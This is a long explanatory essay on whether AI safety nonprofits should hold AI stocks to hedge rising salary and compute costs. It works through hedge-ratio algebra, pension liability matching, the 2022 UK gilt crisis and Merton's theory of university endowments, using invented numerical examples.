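# Should AI safety nonprofits hold AI stock because their costs rise with AI progress?

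## The argument and the terms it needs

AI safety nonprofits are charities and research institutes that work to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Those that do technical research tend to spend heavily on researchers whom AI companies also want to hire, and on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. They rent compute, usually by the chip-hour. Some also keep an endowment, money they invest now to pay for work later.

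Suppose a nonprofit holds $10 million in bonds to pay for next year's research. Then an AI boom begins, companies offer researchers more money, chip rental prices rise, and the same research now costs $11.5 million. The bonds are still worth $10 million, so the nonprofit has to drop a project or leave posts empty. If it had put some of its savings into AI equity (shares in companies whose value depends heavily on AI, whether they develop models, make chips or run cloud services), those savings might have grown along with its costs. Pension funds use similar reasoning when they buy bonds whose value rises and falls with the cost of the pensions they have promised.

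An asset that someone holds for this purpose, because it gains when something else they depend on gets worse, is a hedge. For AI equity to be a good hedge for the nonprofit, four things have to be true:

1. The nonprofit's costs rise when AI advances faster than people expected.
2. AI equity gains value in the same circumstances.
3. The nonprofit's income does not already rise in those circumstances.
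4. The protection is worth the risk of tying savings to one industry, and it beats other ways of fixing costs, such as renting chips for several years at an agreed price.

### What evidence bears on each premise

The evidence on costs comes from payroll records, job offers and chip-rental prices, but only unexpected changes in them matter for hedging. If salaries rise by a predictable 10% every year, the nonprofit needs a bigger budget but has nothing to hedge. Salaries and chip rents also don't have to move together. Chip rents could fall in a year of rapid progress if suppliers built data centers faster than customers filled them.

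Whether AI equity rises at the right time is a question about correlation, a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two quantities move together. At 1 they move in lockstep, at 0 knowing one gives no help in guessing the other, and at -1 they move in opposite directions. The correlation that matters here is between share prices and the nonprofit's own bills. It is tempting to show that each has something to do with AI progress and leave it there, but the link weakens at every step. Suppose costs have a correlation of 0.5 with AI progress, AI equity also has a correlation of 0.5 with AI progress, and nothing else connects them. Then the correlation between costs and equity is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. (Other connections could push it up or down. A general stock-market slump, for instance, might hit share prices while leaving salaries alone.)

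A weak correlation leaves the nonprofit with basis risk, the risk that the hedge and the cost it is meant to cover move differently. This risk can be surprisingly large even when the correlation is strong. *Measuring Hedge Effectiveness for FAS 133 Compliance* (Charnes, Berkman and Koch) examines a rule of thumb from American hedge accounting, under which the gain on a hedge should be between 80% and 125% of the loss it covers. The paper calculates how often a one-for-one hedge would miss that range if both sides were equally volatile. The hedge misses 71% of the time with a correlation of 0.9, and 88% with a correlation of 0.5. The paper rightly criticizes the rule as too harsh, since the ratio swings widely whenever the hedged item barely moves. Still, a nonprofit would be wrong to expect its shares to cover its extra salary costs dollar for dollar.

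A hedge can also cause trouble if its losses arrive before the gains meant to offset them. Charnes and colleagues describe how Franklin Savings and Loan lost money on a hedge in 1990 and maintained that future gains in its business would make up the loss. Regulators rejected the accounting and closed it. A safety nonprofit has no banking regulator, but it could face a similar problem. If AI shares halve, its savings shrink at once, while the salaries it has agreed to pay stay the same.

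A nonprofit's income depends on who its donors are and what they own. The economist Robert Merton found in *Optimal Investment Strategies for University Endowment Funds* that two universities with similar aims and similar endowments can need very different portfolios if their other income differs. Coefficient Giving, a large foundation that funds AI safety research, has so far drawn overwhelmingly on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune. But according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, the next tier of money for the field comes from equity in OpenAI and Anthropic, so a fall in AI equity would also shrink the budget for auditing AI. This is an inference from who owns what, and doesn't show that grants rise and fall with share prices. If it is correct, a nonprofit that depends on such grants is already exposed to AI equity, and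 buying AI stock would increase that exposure.

This is one form of concentration risk, the risk of a large loss from having much of one's wealth or income depend on one thing. According to *Most donors get risk wrong*, an essay by a donation adviser, many donors keep the money they plan to give away at close to maximum risk, often in a single company's stock. To judge whether a hedge is worth adding to that risk, one needs to know the prices of the alternatives (a long chip lease, a multi-year salary commitment, a cash reserve) and the histories of funders whose money was in one asset, and to calculate how large a holding the hedge requires.

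### How much to hold

Suppose the nonprofit wants only to make its budget as predictable as it can. Write L for the planned cost, σc for the volatility of that cost and σe for the volatility of AI equity. Volatility here means the standard deviation of a year's surprises, in percent, or roughly the size of a typical surprise. Write ρ for the correlation between the two. If the nonprofit puts H dollars into AI equity and keeps the rest in something safe, the hole in its budget is the unexpected rise in costs minus the unexpected gain on the shares. The variance of that hole, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

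L²σc² + H²σe² − 2 L H ρ σc σe

The piece with L² is the cost risk that the nonprofit had to begin with. The piece with H² is the risk that the shares bring along, and it is never negative. The piece with the minus sign is what the two cancel out between them, and it helps only if ρ is positive. For a small holding the canceling wins. But the risk from the shares grows with the square of the holding, while the canceling grows only in proportion to it, so sooner or later the shares' own risk catches up. The variance is lowest where

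h* = L × ρ × σc / σe

*Optimal Hedge Ratio*, a course note from the University of Leicester, derives the same rule for a trader who owns an asset and sells futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date) against it. The nonprofit has a cost to cover rather than an asset to protect, so it buys where the trader sells, but the algebra is otherwise the same. Dividing h* by L gives the hedge ratio, the amount of hedge per dollar of cost.

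To use invented but not unrealistic numbers, suppose the planned cost is $10 million with a volatility of 15%, AI equity has a volatility of 30%, and the correlation between the two is 0.3. Then h* is $10 million × 0.3 × 0.15 / 0.30, or $1.5 million.

Substituting h* into the expression for the variance gives (1 − ρ²) L²σc², so even the best possible holding removes only the fraction ρ² of the original variance. With a correlation of 0.3, that is 9%, and the typical budget surprise shrinks from $1.5 million to about $1.43 million. The nonprofit has therefore put $1.5 million into volatile shares to make its typical surprise about $70,000 smaller. A correlation of 0.5 would remove a quarter of the variance and reduce the typical surprise by about 13%. Halving the typical surprise would require a correlation of about 0.87.

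Buying more than h* does not buy more protection. Compared with holding no shares at all, a holding of H changes the variance by

H σe² (H − 2h*)

Below 2h* the bracket is negative and the shares reduce risk, though less and less once the holding has passed h*. At exactly 2h* they do nothing. Above 2h* the bracket is positive, and the nonprofit is less safe than if it had never bought any. With the numbers above, the limit is $3 million:

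| AI equity held | Typical budget surprise |
|---|---|
| None | $1.50 million |
| $1.5 million (h*) | $1.43 million |
| $3 million (2h*) | $1.50 million |
| $5 million | $1.77 million |
| $10 million | $2.92 million |

Holding AI stock could reduce a nonprofit's uncertainty slightly at best. A nonprofit that acted on the argument by moving its whole reserve into AI equity would nearly double that uncertainty.

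Charnes and colleagues use the 2h* limit to define hedging. A position is a hedge if it lowers total variance and speculation if it raises it, whatever the buyer's motive. By that standard, a nonprofit with these numbers and half its reserve in AI equity is speculating, even if it bought the stock out of concern about salaries.

Nobody knows ρ, and h* is proportional to it. A nonprofit that believes the correlation is 0.6 will buy $3 million of shares. If the true figure is 0.3, it has bought twice the true h* and gets no protection. More generally, a nonprofit that follows the formula makes things worse if it overestimates the correlation by more than a factor of two. That seems to me an easy mistake to make with a few years of data, and it is a good reason to buy less than the formula gives.

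The formula also ignores the expected return on the shares and treats L as fixed, as though the nonprofit wanted to do the same work whatever the price. An organization that is happy to postpone its computing-heavy projects until prices fall has less need to hedge.

### Three reasons for owning AI equity

People who worry about AI give several reasons for buying AI stocks, often without distinguishing between them. The cost argument relies on only one, which is that the nonprofit's own costs rise in an AI boom and it wants money to pay them.

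Another reason to hold AI stock is that rapid AI progress might make safety work more urgent, and a donor might want more money in that case even if the price of research never changed. This is usually called mission hedging. *When to diversify*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the broader term mission-correlated investing, and defines it as investing to have more money when money is more valuable, meaning when each dollar does more good.

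This argument and the cost argument both recommend shares that go up in a boom, but they can disagree about when money is most needed. When researchers and chips become more expensive, a dollar buys less research. A donor who follows the mission-correlated rule would therefore want less money in a boom, unless the added urgency outweighs the added expense. A nonprofit with a payroll to meet would want more money because of the same price rise. So evidence that safety work matters more in a boom doesn't show that the nonprofit's costs need hedging, and evidence of rising salaries doesn't by itself support mission hedging.

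A separate argument for holding AI stocks is that they are underpriced because other investors do not see how fast AI will improve. This argument has nothing to do with the nonprofit's costs, and it gives any investor who believes it the same reason to buy. A nonprofit that is hedging, by contrast, would want some AI shares even if it expected them to do no better than the rest of the market, because they pay off when its costs rise.

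A hedger may even want shares that look expensive. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models households that fear a sudden leap in AI will take away much of their income. AI agents built the model and wrote it up from Chen's outline. The households want to own part of whatever displaces them, but they cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that do not exist yet, so they buy publicly traded AI stocks and push up the price. With a 1% chance of such a leap in each period, AI stocks in the model cost roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends as other stocks. That figure depends on assumptions Chen chose, including that the leap cuts household consumption by a quarter, and it does not show that hedging explains today's prices. But if many households do buy for this reason, a nonprofit that buys alongside them pays the same premium and should expect a lower return in exchange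 for the protection.

Chen also includes the possibility that the leap ends in human extinction. This makes AI stocks less valuable as a hedge in the model, because no one would be alive to spend the dividends. A safety nonprofit has a milder version of this problem, since its shares have to pay off while there is still time to spend the money on research.

Nobody appears to have published the cost argument for AI safety nonprofits specifically, but its parts are older. The formula comes from the theory of hedging with futures. The idea that an endowment can protect an institution against unexpected changes in its costs comes from Merton, who had universities in mind. The suggestion that people worried about AI might hold AI stocks comes from the mission-hedging literature, though the reason given there is mostly that their money would do more good in a boom, not that their costs would be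 higher. Pension funds have the longest practice in matching investments to future costs, but they have an advantage over research nonprofits because a promised pension is much better defined than the cost of next year's research.

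## How pension funds match assets to promised payments

Suppose a pension fund owes $1,000 in ten years and interest rates are 4%. It needs about $676 today, because $676 growing at 4% a year for ten years comes to $1,000. If rates then fall to 3%, the fund still owes $1,000 on the same date, but it would now need about $744 to cover the payment, so the present value of the debt has grown by about 10%.

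Whether this hurts the fund depends on how it invested its $676. If the money is in a bank account that now pays 3%, it will grow to only $908, leaving the fund $92 short. If the fund instead bought a bond that pays $1,000 in ten years and nothing before then, the bond is now also worth $744, because anyone else would have to set aside that much to get $1,000 on that date. The bond has risen in value along with the debt, so the fund can ignore the fall in rates. Choosing investments that rise and fall with the payments they must cover is called asset-liability matching.

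Buying the bond protects the fund if interest rates fall, but the fund also misses the gain if they rise. If rates had risen to 5%, money in the bank would have grown to $1,100, which is $100 more than the fund needed, while the bond would still have paid $1,000.

### Immunization

Real funds owe many payments on different dates, and most bonds pay interest along the way. In *Review of the Principles of Life-Office Valuations*, Redington (1952) worked out how a life insurer in that position could protect itself. He defined matching broadly, as arranging assets so that they and the liabilities are equally vulnerable to whatever affects both. An insurer that holds dollars because it owes dollars is matching in this sense, and so is a nonprofit that holds AI equity because its costs rise with AI. Redington used "immunization" more narrowly, to mean protecting a fund against changes in interest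 rates.

His main rule is that the assets must have the same "mean term" as the liabilities. He used this term for the average time until the payments are due, with each payment weighted by its present value. To match a single payment due in ten years, with rates at 2.5%, an ordinary interest-paying bond has to mature in about 11.5 years, because the interest arrives early and pulls the average down to ten. If rates then fall, the fund earns less when it reinvests that interest, but it can offset the loss by selling the bond after ten years, when the bond still has 18 months to run and fetches a higher price than expected.

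A second rule is that the payments from the assets should be more spread out in time than the payments the fund owes. To see why, write S for the surplus (the value of the assets minus the value of the liabilities) and suppose it starts at zero. If interest rates change by a small amount ε, the new surplus is roughly

ε S′ + ½ ε² S″

where S′ and S″ are the first and second derivatives of the surplus with respect to the interest rate. Equal mean terms make S′ zero. The wider spread makes S″ positive, and since ε² is positive whether rates rise or fall, the fund comes out slightly ahead either way. In the example above, the fund could put half of its $676 into a five-year bond and half into a fifteen-year bond, both paying everything at the end. It would gain about 87 cents if rates fell to 3% and about 70 cents if they rose to 5%.

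These seemingly free gains depend on Redington's simplifying assumption that interest rates are the same for every maturity and move together. If fifteen-year rates rose while the others did not change, the fund would lose money. A fund can avoid this by buying bonds that pay out exactly when each bill falls due, which Redington called absolute matching. According to *The Evolution of Asset/Liability Management* (2013), this approach, then called dedication, was popular when interest rates were high in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

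Redington acknowledged that the right portfolio changes as time passes and rates move, so the fund has to keep trading. He thought putting his theory into practice would often be impossible, and he wasn't sure a fund should always want to. For research budgets, a bigger limit is that Redington assumed the payments are fixed and certain, as Shiu points out in *Asset/Liability Management*. A nonprofit can't work out the mean term of salaries it hasn't yet negotiated.

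### Credit for moving with the liabilities

When the payments are uncertain, a fund usually can't find an asset that matches them exactly, so it has to decide how much mismatch to accept. *Portfolio Optimization Within a Surplus Framework* (Leibowitz and Henriksson, 1988) proposes treating the liabilities as a short position, as if the fund had sold an asset that it must later buy back, and measuring risk and return on the surplus (assets minus liabilities) rather than on the assets alone.

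William Sharpe and Lawrence Tint put this idea into a convenient formula in *Liabilities: A New Approach* (1990). *Efficient Portfolios in the Asset Liability Context* (1995) builds on their model because it stays so close to ordinary portfolio theory. Write A for the value of the assets, L for the value of the liabilities, and R_A and R_L for the rates at which they grow. The fund chooses the portfolio that makes this as large as possible:

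E(R_A) − Var(R_A)/t + (2k/t) × (L/A) × Cov(R_A, R_L)

Here t is the fund's tolerance for risk, and k is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the fund gives its liabilities. The first two terms are what any investor would use, the expected return minus a penalty for volatility. The last term is the credit for covarying with the liabilities, where the covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two volatilities. This credit comes from the same canceling that produced the variance-minimizing holding earlier. A fund may reasonably prefer an asset with a lower expected return if this credit is large enough.

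The invented nonprofit from earlier has $10 million in reserve and $10 million in planned costs. Volatility is 15% for its costs and 30% for AI equity, and the correlation between them is 0.3. If it moved the whole reserve into AI equity, the volatility penalty would be 0.09/t and the credit, with k at 1, would be 0.027/t, which offsets less than a third of the penalty. For a small holding, the credit exceeds the penalty, and if the nonprofit cares only about risk, the best holding is again $1.5 million.

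If k is one half, the credit halves, and the best holding also halves, to $750,000. If k is zero, there is no credit and no hedging reason to own the shares. So the nonprofit needs to decide how far to treat its planned costs as obligations, which data on share prices can't settle.

Data on costs won't always settle the remaining questions either. In *Asset Allocation by Surplus Optimization*, Ezra (1991) argued that a company should manage its pension plan by the plan's net worth, much as it would manage an operating division. But he warned that different models of the liabilities give radically different estimates of their risk, and that the assumption about salary growth matters enormously.

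### Pensions that depend on future wages

A traditional American company pension is based on years of service and final pay. At a typical rate of 2% per year of service, someone who retires after 30 years on a salary of $80,000 gets $48,000 a year. If wages grow faster than expected and the final salary is $100,000, the pension is $60,000. Until that person retires, wage growth raises the pension the employer will owe. Among pensions, this is the closest parallel to a nonprofit worried about rising salaries.

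Actuaries measure such a promise in two ways. The accrued benefit is what the employer would owe if the worker left today, based on current pay. The projected benefit also includes future raises. Benzoni and Chyruk (2009) explain in *Investing over the life cycle with long-run labor income risk* that an employer hedges accrued benefits with bonds because the amounts are known. Hedging projected benefits also requires some stocks if wages and stocks rise together in the long run.

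The economist Fischer Black suggested this in 1989 without working out how much stock it would justify. Lucas, in *Commentary* (2006), quantified the idea with a model in which wages respond slowly to a stock-market boom. Each year the total value of workers' future earnings moves part of the way toward a fixed ratio to the value of the stock market, and current pay moves part of the way toward its usual share of those future earnings. In the model, the correlation between wage growth and stock returns is near zero over one year, as in the historical data, but rises to 0.11 over three years and 0.36 over five.

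Lucas then estimated how much weight stock returns should get in the interest rate an employer uses to value the pension today. The more the pension behaves like a stock, the higher the weight. It is about 6% for a worker five years from retirement, about 20% at ten years, and 39% at twenty. The portfolio that hedges a current worker's pension holds a larger share of stock than these weights, because the employer sells the stock and switches to bonds if the worker leaves. Once someone has retired or left, their pension no longer depends on wages, and bonds are the natural hedge.

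Lucas concluded that banning stocks in pension plans would be a mistake, but that the typical company held far more stock than hedging could justify. Public plans also moved toward stocks. In *How Should Public Pension Plans Invest?*, Lucas and Zeldes (2009) cite an estimate that state and local plans went from about 40% in equities in the late 1980s to about 70%. In earlier work on company plans, summarized by Benzoni and Chyruk, Lucas and Zeldes found that companies with few retirees held more stock, as hedging would predict, but many companies with mostly retired workers also held a lot. Hedging justified owning some stock, but many plans held much more than it supported, and I would expect a nonprofit whose board already likes AI shares to be tempted to do the same.

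### How long wages take to follow

Lucas chose the speeds in her model so that its short-run correlations would look realistic. Benzoni, Collin-Dufresne and Goldstein (2007), in *Portfolio Choice over the Life-Cycle when the Stock and Labor Markets are Cointegrated*, tried to estimate the link from American data on labor income and dividends. Two series are cointegrated if each can drift far but the gap between them tends to close. In their model, the gap between wages and dividends closes at a rate κ (kappa) per year. Their main value for κ is 0.15, and they consider values from 0.05 to 0.20.

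In their basic model share prices move in proportion to dividends, and wages do all the catching up. If stocks rise unexpectedly, the fraction of the rise that has reached wages after T years is, on average, 1 − e^(−κT):

| Years after the rise in stocks | Slow (κ = 0.05) | Main case (κ = 0.15) | Fast (κ = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 20% | 26% |
| 3 | 14% | 36% | 45% |
| 5 | 22% | 53% | 63% |
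| 10 | 39% | 78% | 86% |
| 20 | 63% | 95% | 98% |

If a nonprofit spends three years of savings evenly, the average dollar goes out after 18 months, when only about a fifth of a rise in stocks has reached wages in the main case. Lucas's correlation is also low over three years, at 0.11, so even the best possible holding would remove only about 1% of the variance in costs. Over five years the correlation is 0.36, and the best holding would remove about 13%. The case for holding stocks would be much stronger for an endowment meant to pay salaries for 20 years than for a reserve meant to last until the next big grant.

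The long-run link is also uncertain. Benzoni and colleagues found evidence for it in data from 1929 to 2004, but not when they used only the years after the Second World War. They point out that such tests have little statistical power. If the gap takes about 20 years to close, 60 years of data amount to roughly three independent observations. They therefore rely partly on economic reasoning. Without some link, wages would eventually take almost all of national income or almost none. That seems right to me, but we can infer little from it about any particular decade. Benzoni and Chyruk also cite work by Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh suggesting the opposite, that the value of future earnings tends to fall when financial assets do well.

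Even if the link is real, it doesn't always favor owning stocks. An employer that must pay future wages, or pensions based on them, gains from an asset that rises with wages. A worker who will receive those wages already has something that behaves like stock. Benzoni and colleagues conclude that young workers should hold no stocks at all under their main assumptions, and should even bet against the market if they can. (With a somewhat greater appetite for risk, the same workers would invest heavily in stocks.)

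Boelaars and Mehlkopf (2019) reach a similar conclusion about collective pension funds, which can spread a stock-market loss over members who haven't started work yet. This can justify taking more stock risk if the crash doesn't affect those future members' wages. If wages eventually follow stocks down, future members bear lower wages as well as a share of the fund's loss, and the paper finds that funds should take less stock risk. A nonprofit is in an employer's position because it pays wages, but if its donors' wealth rises and falls with AI shares, its income puts it partly in a worker's position.

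All of this evidence is about average wages and the whole stock market. Pay in AI may follow AI share prices more quickly, but that would need its own evidence.

### When a good match runs out of cash

In September 2022, British pension funds that had matched their liabilities well got into serious trouble because they had borrowed to do it. They owed pensions decades into the future, and long-dated gilts (British government bonds) were the obvious match. But many funds also wanted shares and property for the higher expected return, so they used liability-driven investment, which gave them the protection of a large gilt holding while they put up only part of the money.

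Suppose a pension fund has £300 and owes pensions worth £300 today. It keeps £200 in shares and property and puts £100 into a matching fund, which borrows another £200 and buys £300 of gilts. Then interest rates rise enough to cut the value of long-dated gilts by 20%. The gilts and the pensions are now each worth £240. After subtracting the £200 loan and adding the £200 of shares and property, the pension fund has £240, which still equals what it owes.

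The lenders look only at the matching fund, which now has £200 of debt and £40 of its own money. Its debt is now five times its own money, up from twice. To get back to twice, it must either get £40 in cash from the pension fund within days or sell £120 of gilts. The pensions cost £60 less on paper, but this brings in no cash. If the matching fund sells, the pension fund loses half of its remaining protection just before rates might fall again.

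Gilt yields had been rising through 2022. On September 23 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and 30-year yields rose by more than a percentage point within days. Matching funds across the country needed cash at once. Some pooled the money of many small pension schemes, which could not all deliver cash quickly. The funds sold gilts, which pushed prices down further and led to new demands for cash.

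On September 28 the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day until October 14. Yields fell sharply the day it made the offer. It later raised the daily limit to £10 billion and added inflation-linked gilts. It bought about £19 billion in total, far less than it had offered to, and had sold everything by the following January. The purchases gave the funds time to sell other assets and reduce their borrowing, and the deadline encouraged them to do so quickly.

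A nonprofit can face this kind of demand for cash if it uses futures or borrows against its AI shares, but not if it simply buys the shares with its own money. Even then, the shares can lose value before its payroll falls, and it may have to sell them at a low price to pay that month's bills.

### A debt and a plan

An employer must pay the pension benefits its workers have already earned unless it goes bankrupt, but a nonprofit can shrink, delay or drop most of its planned spending. If salaries rise by 15%, it can hire six people instead of seven without breaking a legal obligation.

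It does have some real debts:

- rent for the rest of its office lease
- salaries through any notice period or fixed term, plus whatever severance and unused leave its contracts or the law require
- payments for reserved compute, which it usually owes whether or not it uses the chips
- grants that it has formally promised to other people

The costs a nonprofit already owes, such as rent and payments for reserved chips, look like accrued pension benefits. The nonprofit can match them the same way, with cash and short-term bonds that mature as the bills come due. Most of these costs are fixed in dollars, so the rent and the price of reserved chips would stay the same even if AI took off next year. New hires, pay raises and the next compute contract would cost more, but the nonprofit doesn't owe any of these yet.

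This considerably weakens the analogy with pension funds, because the nonprofit is free to cut most of the spending that AI equity could hedge. That freedom has limits, though, since a team that took years to build may not come back after layoffs, and half of a research project may have much less than half the value of the whole.

Sharpe and Tint's k is a reasonable way to express this judgment. Suppose the nonprofit already owes $3 million of the invented $10 million budget at fixed prices, and the 15% volatility applies only to the other $7 million. If it treats that $7 million as a debt (k = 1), the holding that minimizes its risk falls from $1.5 million to $1.05 million. If it gives the $7 million half the weight of a debt (k = 0.5), that holding is about $525,000.

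## Robert Merton's rule for university endowments

Merton's 1993 chapter on university endowments explains why an institution might want to hedge costs it plans to pay but doesn't yet owe. The cost argument for AI stock applies his theory.

In Merton's model, a university values money only because it pays for activities such as teaching and research. The cost of each activity changes unpredictably, so an endowment can lose buying power without losing market value.

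Under the standard approach, managers treated the endowment as the university's only asset and looked for the highest expected return at a given level of risk, so every university got much the same advice. A portfolio that protects against rising costs looks worse by that standard because it is more volatile than other portfolios with the same expected return. Merton accepted the extra volatility because the portfolio gains value when the university's costs rise.

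### Buying houses to pay professors

Faculty salaries are probably the largest cost at most universities. Universities of similar quality compete for the same professors, so each has to offer them a similar standard of living. Merton reasoned that the cost of providing it varies between universities mostly because of housing. When homes near one campus become more expensive, that university has to pay its professors more than its rivals do.

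Suppose a university employs 1,000 professors, and local rents rise by $5,000 a year more than rents near its rivals. To keep its offers competitive, it has to spend about $5 million more a year on salaries (ignoring taxes). If it owned 1,000 local homes and rented them out, it would also collect about $5 million more a year in rent. If local rents fell instead, it would lose rental income but could give smaller raises.

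Merton saw houses around a university's own campus as protection against rising housing costs for its professors, who live in those homes. An ordinary analysis of risk and return would almost never justify putting much of an endowment into them. His reason also differs from the common claim that real estate protects against inflation, which he thought the evidence did not clearly support. He suggested that a university with large laboratories or a harsh climate might similarly hold oil to protect against its energy bills.

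A safety nonprofit in San Francisco could use the same argument to justify buying local homes. The case for AI shares is less direct, because researchers have to pay rent but don't have to buy AI shares.

### The formula

Merton's equation 14 covers the simple case in which each cost has an asset that moves exactly in step with it. The amount the university should hold of asset i is

Aᵇ + Hᵢ × (gᵢ Sᵢ / σᵢ), where Aᵇ = A × bᵢ

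The product A × bᵢ is the ordinary demand, which any investor would have. Here bᵢ measures how attractive the asset's expected return is given its risk, and A measures how much risk the university can tolerate.

The rest is the hedging term. Sᵢ is the cost of one unit of an activity, such as a year of a professor's time, gᵢ is the volatility of that cost, and σᵢ is the volatility of the asset. The fraction gᵢSᵢ/σᵢ is the amount of the asset that would gain a dollar whenever the unit cost rose by a dollar. Hᵢ is the number of such hedges the university wants. It equals the number of extra dollars the university would need, if the unit cost rose by a dollar, for another dollar to be exactly as useful to it as before.

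Hᵢ is positive if higher costs make money more useful to the university, which should then hold more of the asset than an ordinary investor would. Higher costs can also make money less useful, because each dollar buys less. In that case Hᵢ is negative, and the university should hold less of the asset than an ordinary investor would.

Universities that face the same costs would all use the same hedge, but they might want different amounts of it. When no asset follows a cost exactly, the university uses the portfolio that follows it most closely.

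### How risk aversion changes the answer

For a charity that produces one kind of output, the sign of the hedging term depends on its risk aversion, γ. Suppose the charity has wealth W and each unit of output costs S, so it can produce Q = W/S units. Suppose also that the value of this output is Q^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log Q if γ is 1. When output grows by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by about γ%. If γ is zero, the hundredth research project is worth as much as the first.

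An extra dollar buys 1/S units, each worth Q^(−γ), so the value of the dollar is

Q^(−γ)/S = W^(−γ) × S^(γ−1)

If costs rise by 1%, the dollar buys 1% less. But the charity also produces 1% less in total, which makes each unit about γ% more valuable. The dollar's value therefore changes by about (γ − 1)%.

Now let x be the share of wealth in AI equity, and let m be the return that the charity expects from AI equity beyond what a safe asset pays. A 1% surprise gain on the shares raises wealth by x% and lowers the value of a dollar by γx%. The charity should keep buying until one more dollar of shares would add nothing to the expected value of its output, which happens when

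m − γ x σe² + (γ − 1) ρ σc σe = 0

where, as before, σc and σe are the volatilities of costs and AI equity, and ρ is the correlation between them. Solving for x gives

x = m/(γσe²) + (1 − 1/γ) × ρ × σc/σe

The term with m is the ordinary demand, and the rest is the hedging share of wealth. As γ grows, the hedging share approaches ρ × σc/σe, the share that minimizes variance. The hedging share is half of that limit when γ is 2 and nine-tenths when γ is 10. Setting Sharpe and Tint's weight k to one half also halved the hedge, so treating planned spending as half a debt gives the same hedge as a γ of 2.

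The hedging share is zero when γ is 1 and negative when γ is below 1. Merton assumed logarithmic values, which correspond to a γ of 1, when he worked out a complete solution to his model, so that solution has no cost hedge.

To see why, suppose a charity has $10 million, and an AI boom and a slump are equally likely. Each project costs $1.25 million in a boom and $800,000 in a slump. The charity can buy shares that gain $1 million in a boom and lose $1 million in a slump, or make the opposite bet. Both bets break even on average. The last three columns give the guaranteed number of projects that the charity would consider as good as each option.

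| | Projects in a boom | Projects in a slump | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 8.0 | 12.5 | 10.25 | 10.00 | 9.76 |
| AI shares | 8.8 | 11.25 | 10.03 | 9.95 | 9.88 |
| Opposite bet | 7.2 | 13.75 | 10.48 | 9.95 | 9.45 |

Holding the shares narrows the gap between the number of projects funded in the slump and in the boom, but lowers the average. It moves money from the slump, when $1 million buys 1.25 projects, to the boom, when it buys only 0.8. A charity with a γ of 2 would accept the lower average, while one with a γ of 1 would make neither bet.

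A charity that cares only about its expected output has a γ of zero, and it should prefer assets that do well when its costs fall. It might still buy AI shares for their return, but a small purchase would raise its expected output only if m exceeded ρσcσe, which is 1.35 percentage points a year with the invented nonprofit's numbers. The shares' correlation with its costs would count against them. The donor in the first section who wanted less money when research became expensive was reasoning like a charity with a γ below 1.

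The right value of γ depends partly on whether the charity counts only its own output or the whole field's. A small nonprofit produces a tiny part of all safety research, so if it cares about the field as a whole, its next project may be worth nearly as much as its last. That suggests a γ near zero, at least for risks that don't affect the rest of the field. But AI booms probably raise costs for every safety group at once, which reduces the field's total output too.

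A nonprofit that needs to keep a core team together has another reason to be cautious. *Optimal portfolio and spending rules for endowment funds* (Kashif, Menoncin and Owadally, 2019) adds a minimum level of spending to a model of this kind. The fund sets aside enough safe assets to cover the minimum and takes risks only with the rest. If γ is 2 and a fund spends $10 million, of which $6 million is the minimum, it behaves toward small risks as though γ were 2 × 10/(10 − 6), or 5.

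Their model doesn't include uncertain costs. But if the minimum is an amount of research, and its price rises with the price of everything else, the hedging share rises from half to four-fifths of the variance-minimizing share, and the ordinary demand falls by 60%. A nonprofit with a team to protect would have more reason to hold AI shares as a hedge and less reason to hold them for their return.

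### Income from outside the endowment

Universities also receive gifts, grants and business income. Merton proposed a four-step procedure for taking these into account:

1. Estimate what each source of income would be worth if the university could sell it, and which investments it behaves like.
2. Add these values to the endowment to get the university's total wealth.
3. Choose the best mix of investments for that total.
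4. Subtract what the university already has through its outside income, and buy the remainder.

In Merton's example, a university has a $400 million endowment and outside income worth $200 million. The income behaves like $100 million of stocks and $100 million of cash. The university decides to hold 60% of its $600 million total, or $360 million, in stocks. Its income already provides the equivalent of $100 million, so it puts $260 million of the endowment in stocks and keeps the other $140 million in cash.

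The answer changes a lot if the outside income behaves differently:

| What the $200 million behaves like | Stocks in the endowment | Cash in the endowment |
|---|---|---|
| All cash | $360 million | $40 million |
| Half stocks, half cash | $260 million | $140 million |
| All stocks | $160 million | $240 million |

Outside income affects the endowment in two ways. With no outside income, a university that wanted 60% in stocks would buy $240 million of them. The income adds $200 million of wealth, which raises the university's stock target by $120 million. Merton called this the wealth effect. The income also replaces $100 million of stocks that the endowment would otherwise hold, which he called the substitution effect. In his example the two effects nearly cancel, and the university buys $20 million more stock than it would without the income.

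Merton used the term "shadow" investment for exposure that comes through gifts and grants. If alumni give more when the stock market does well, the university has a shadow investment in stocks. If many of its donors are technology entrepreneurs, it has a shadow investment in technology companies and should hold less of them in its endowment. This applies even to a school full of technology experts, because its fortunes already depend on that industry. An AI safety nonprofit may have similar exposure to AI equity through its donors.

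The shadow investment can be larger than the income itself. In the formal version of the model, income that falls by 2% whenever stocks fall by 1% counts as twice its value in stocks. If the $200 million in the example behaved this way, it would count as $400 million of stocks, which is $40 million more than the target of $360 million. The endowment should then bet against stocks by selling $40 million short. Merton pointed out that a university might not want to short a donor's company, since the donor could take offense.

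Hoxby (2014), in *Endowment Management Based on a Positive Model of the University*, applies similar reasoning to a university's work. A university whose research and teaching depend heavily on demand for software should avoid investing its endowment in the software industry.

### The biotechnology institute

Merton also described a specialized biology institute that receives grants from biotech companies and gifts from successful alumni. Both sources of income probably grow when biotech companies prosper, so the institute has a large shadow investment in biotech. On this basis, it should hold few or no biotech shares.

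But biotech companies also hire scientists. In a boom they offer higher salaries, and the institute has to pay more to keep its best people. Merton concluded that if this cost rises by considerably more than the institute's income from grants and tuition, the institute may do well to put some of its endowment into biotech shares after all. A safety nonprofit has much the same problem with AI companies.

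As an invented example, suppose the institute has a $100 million endowment and expects another $100 million in gifts and grants. Its costs have a volatility of 15%, biotech shares have a volatility of 30%, and the correlation between them is 0.4. With a γ of 2, the hedging share is ½ × 0.4 × 0.15/0.30, or 10% of total wealth, which is $20 million. If the institute would also want $6 million of biotech shares as an ordinary investment, its total holding would be $26 million.

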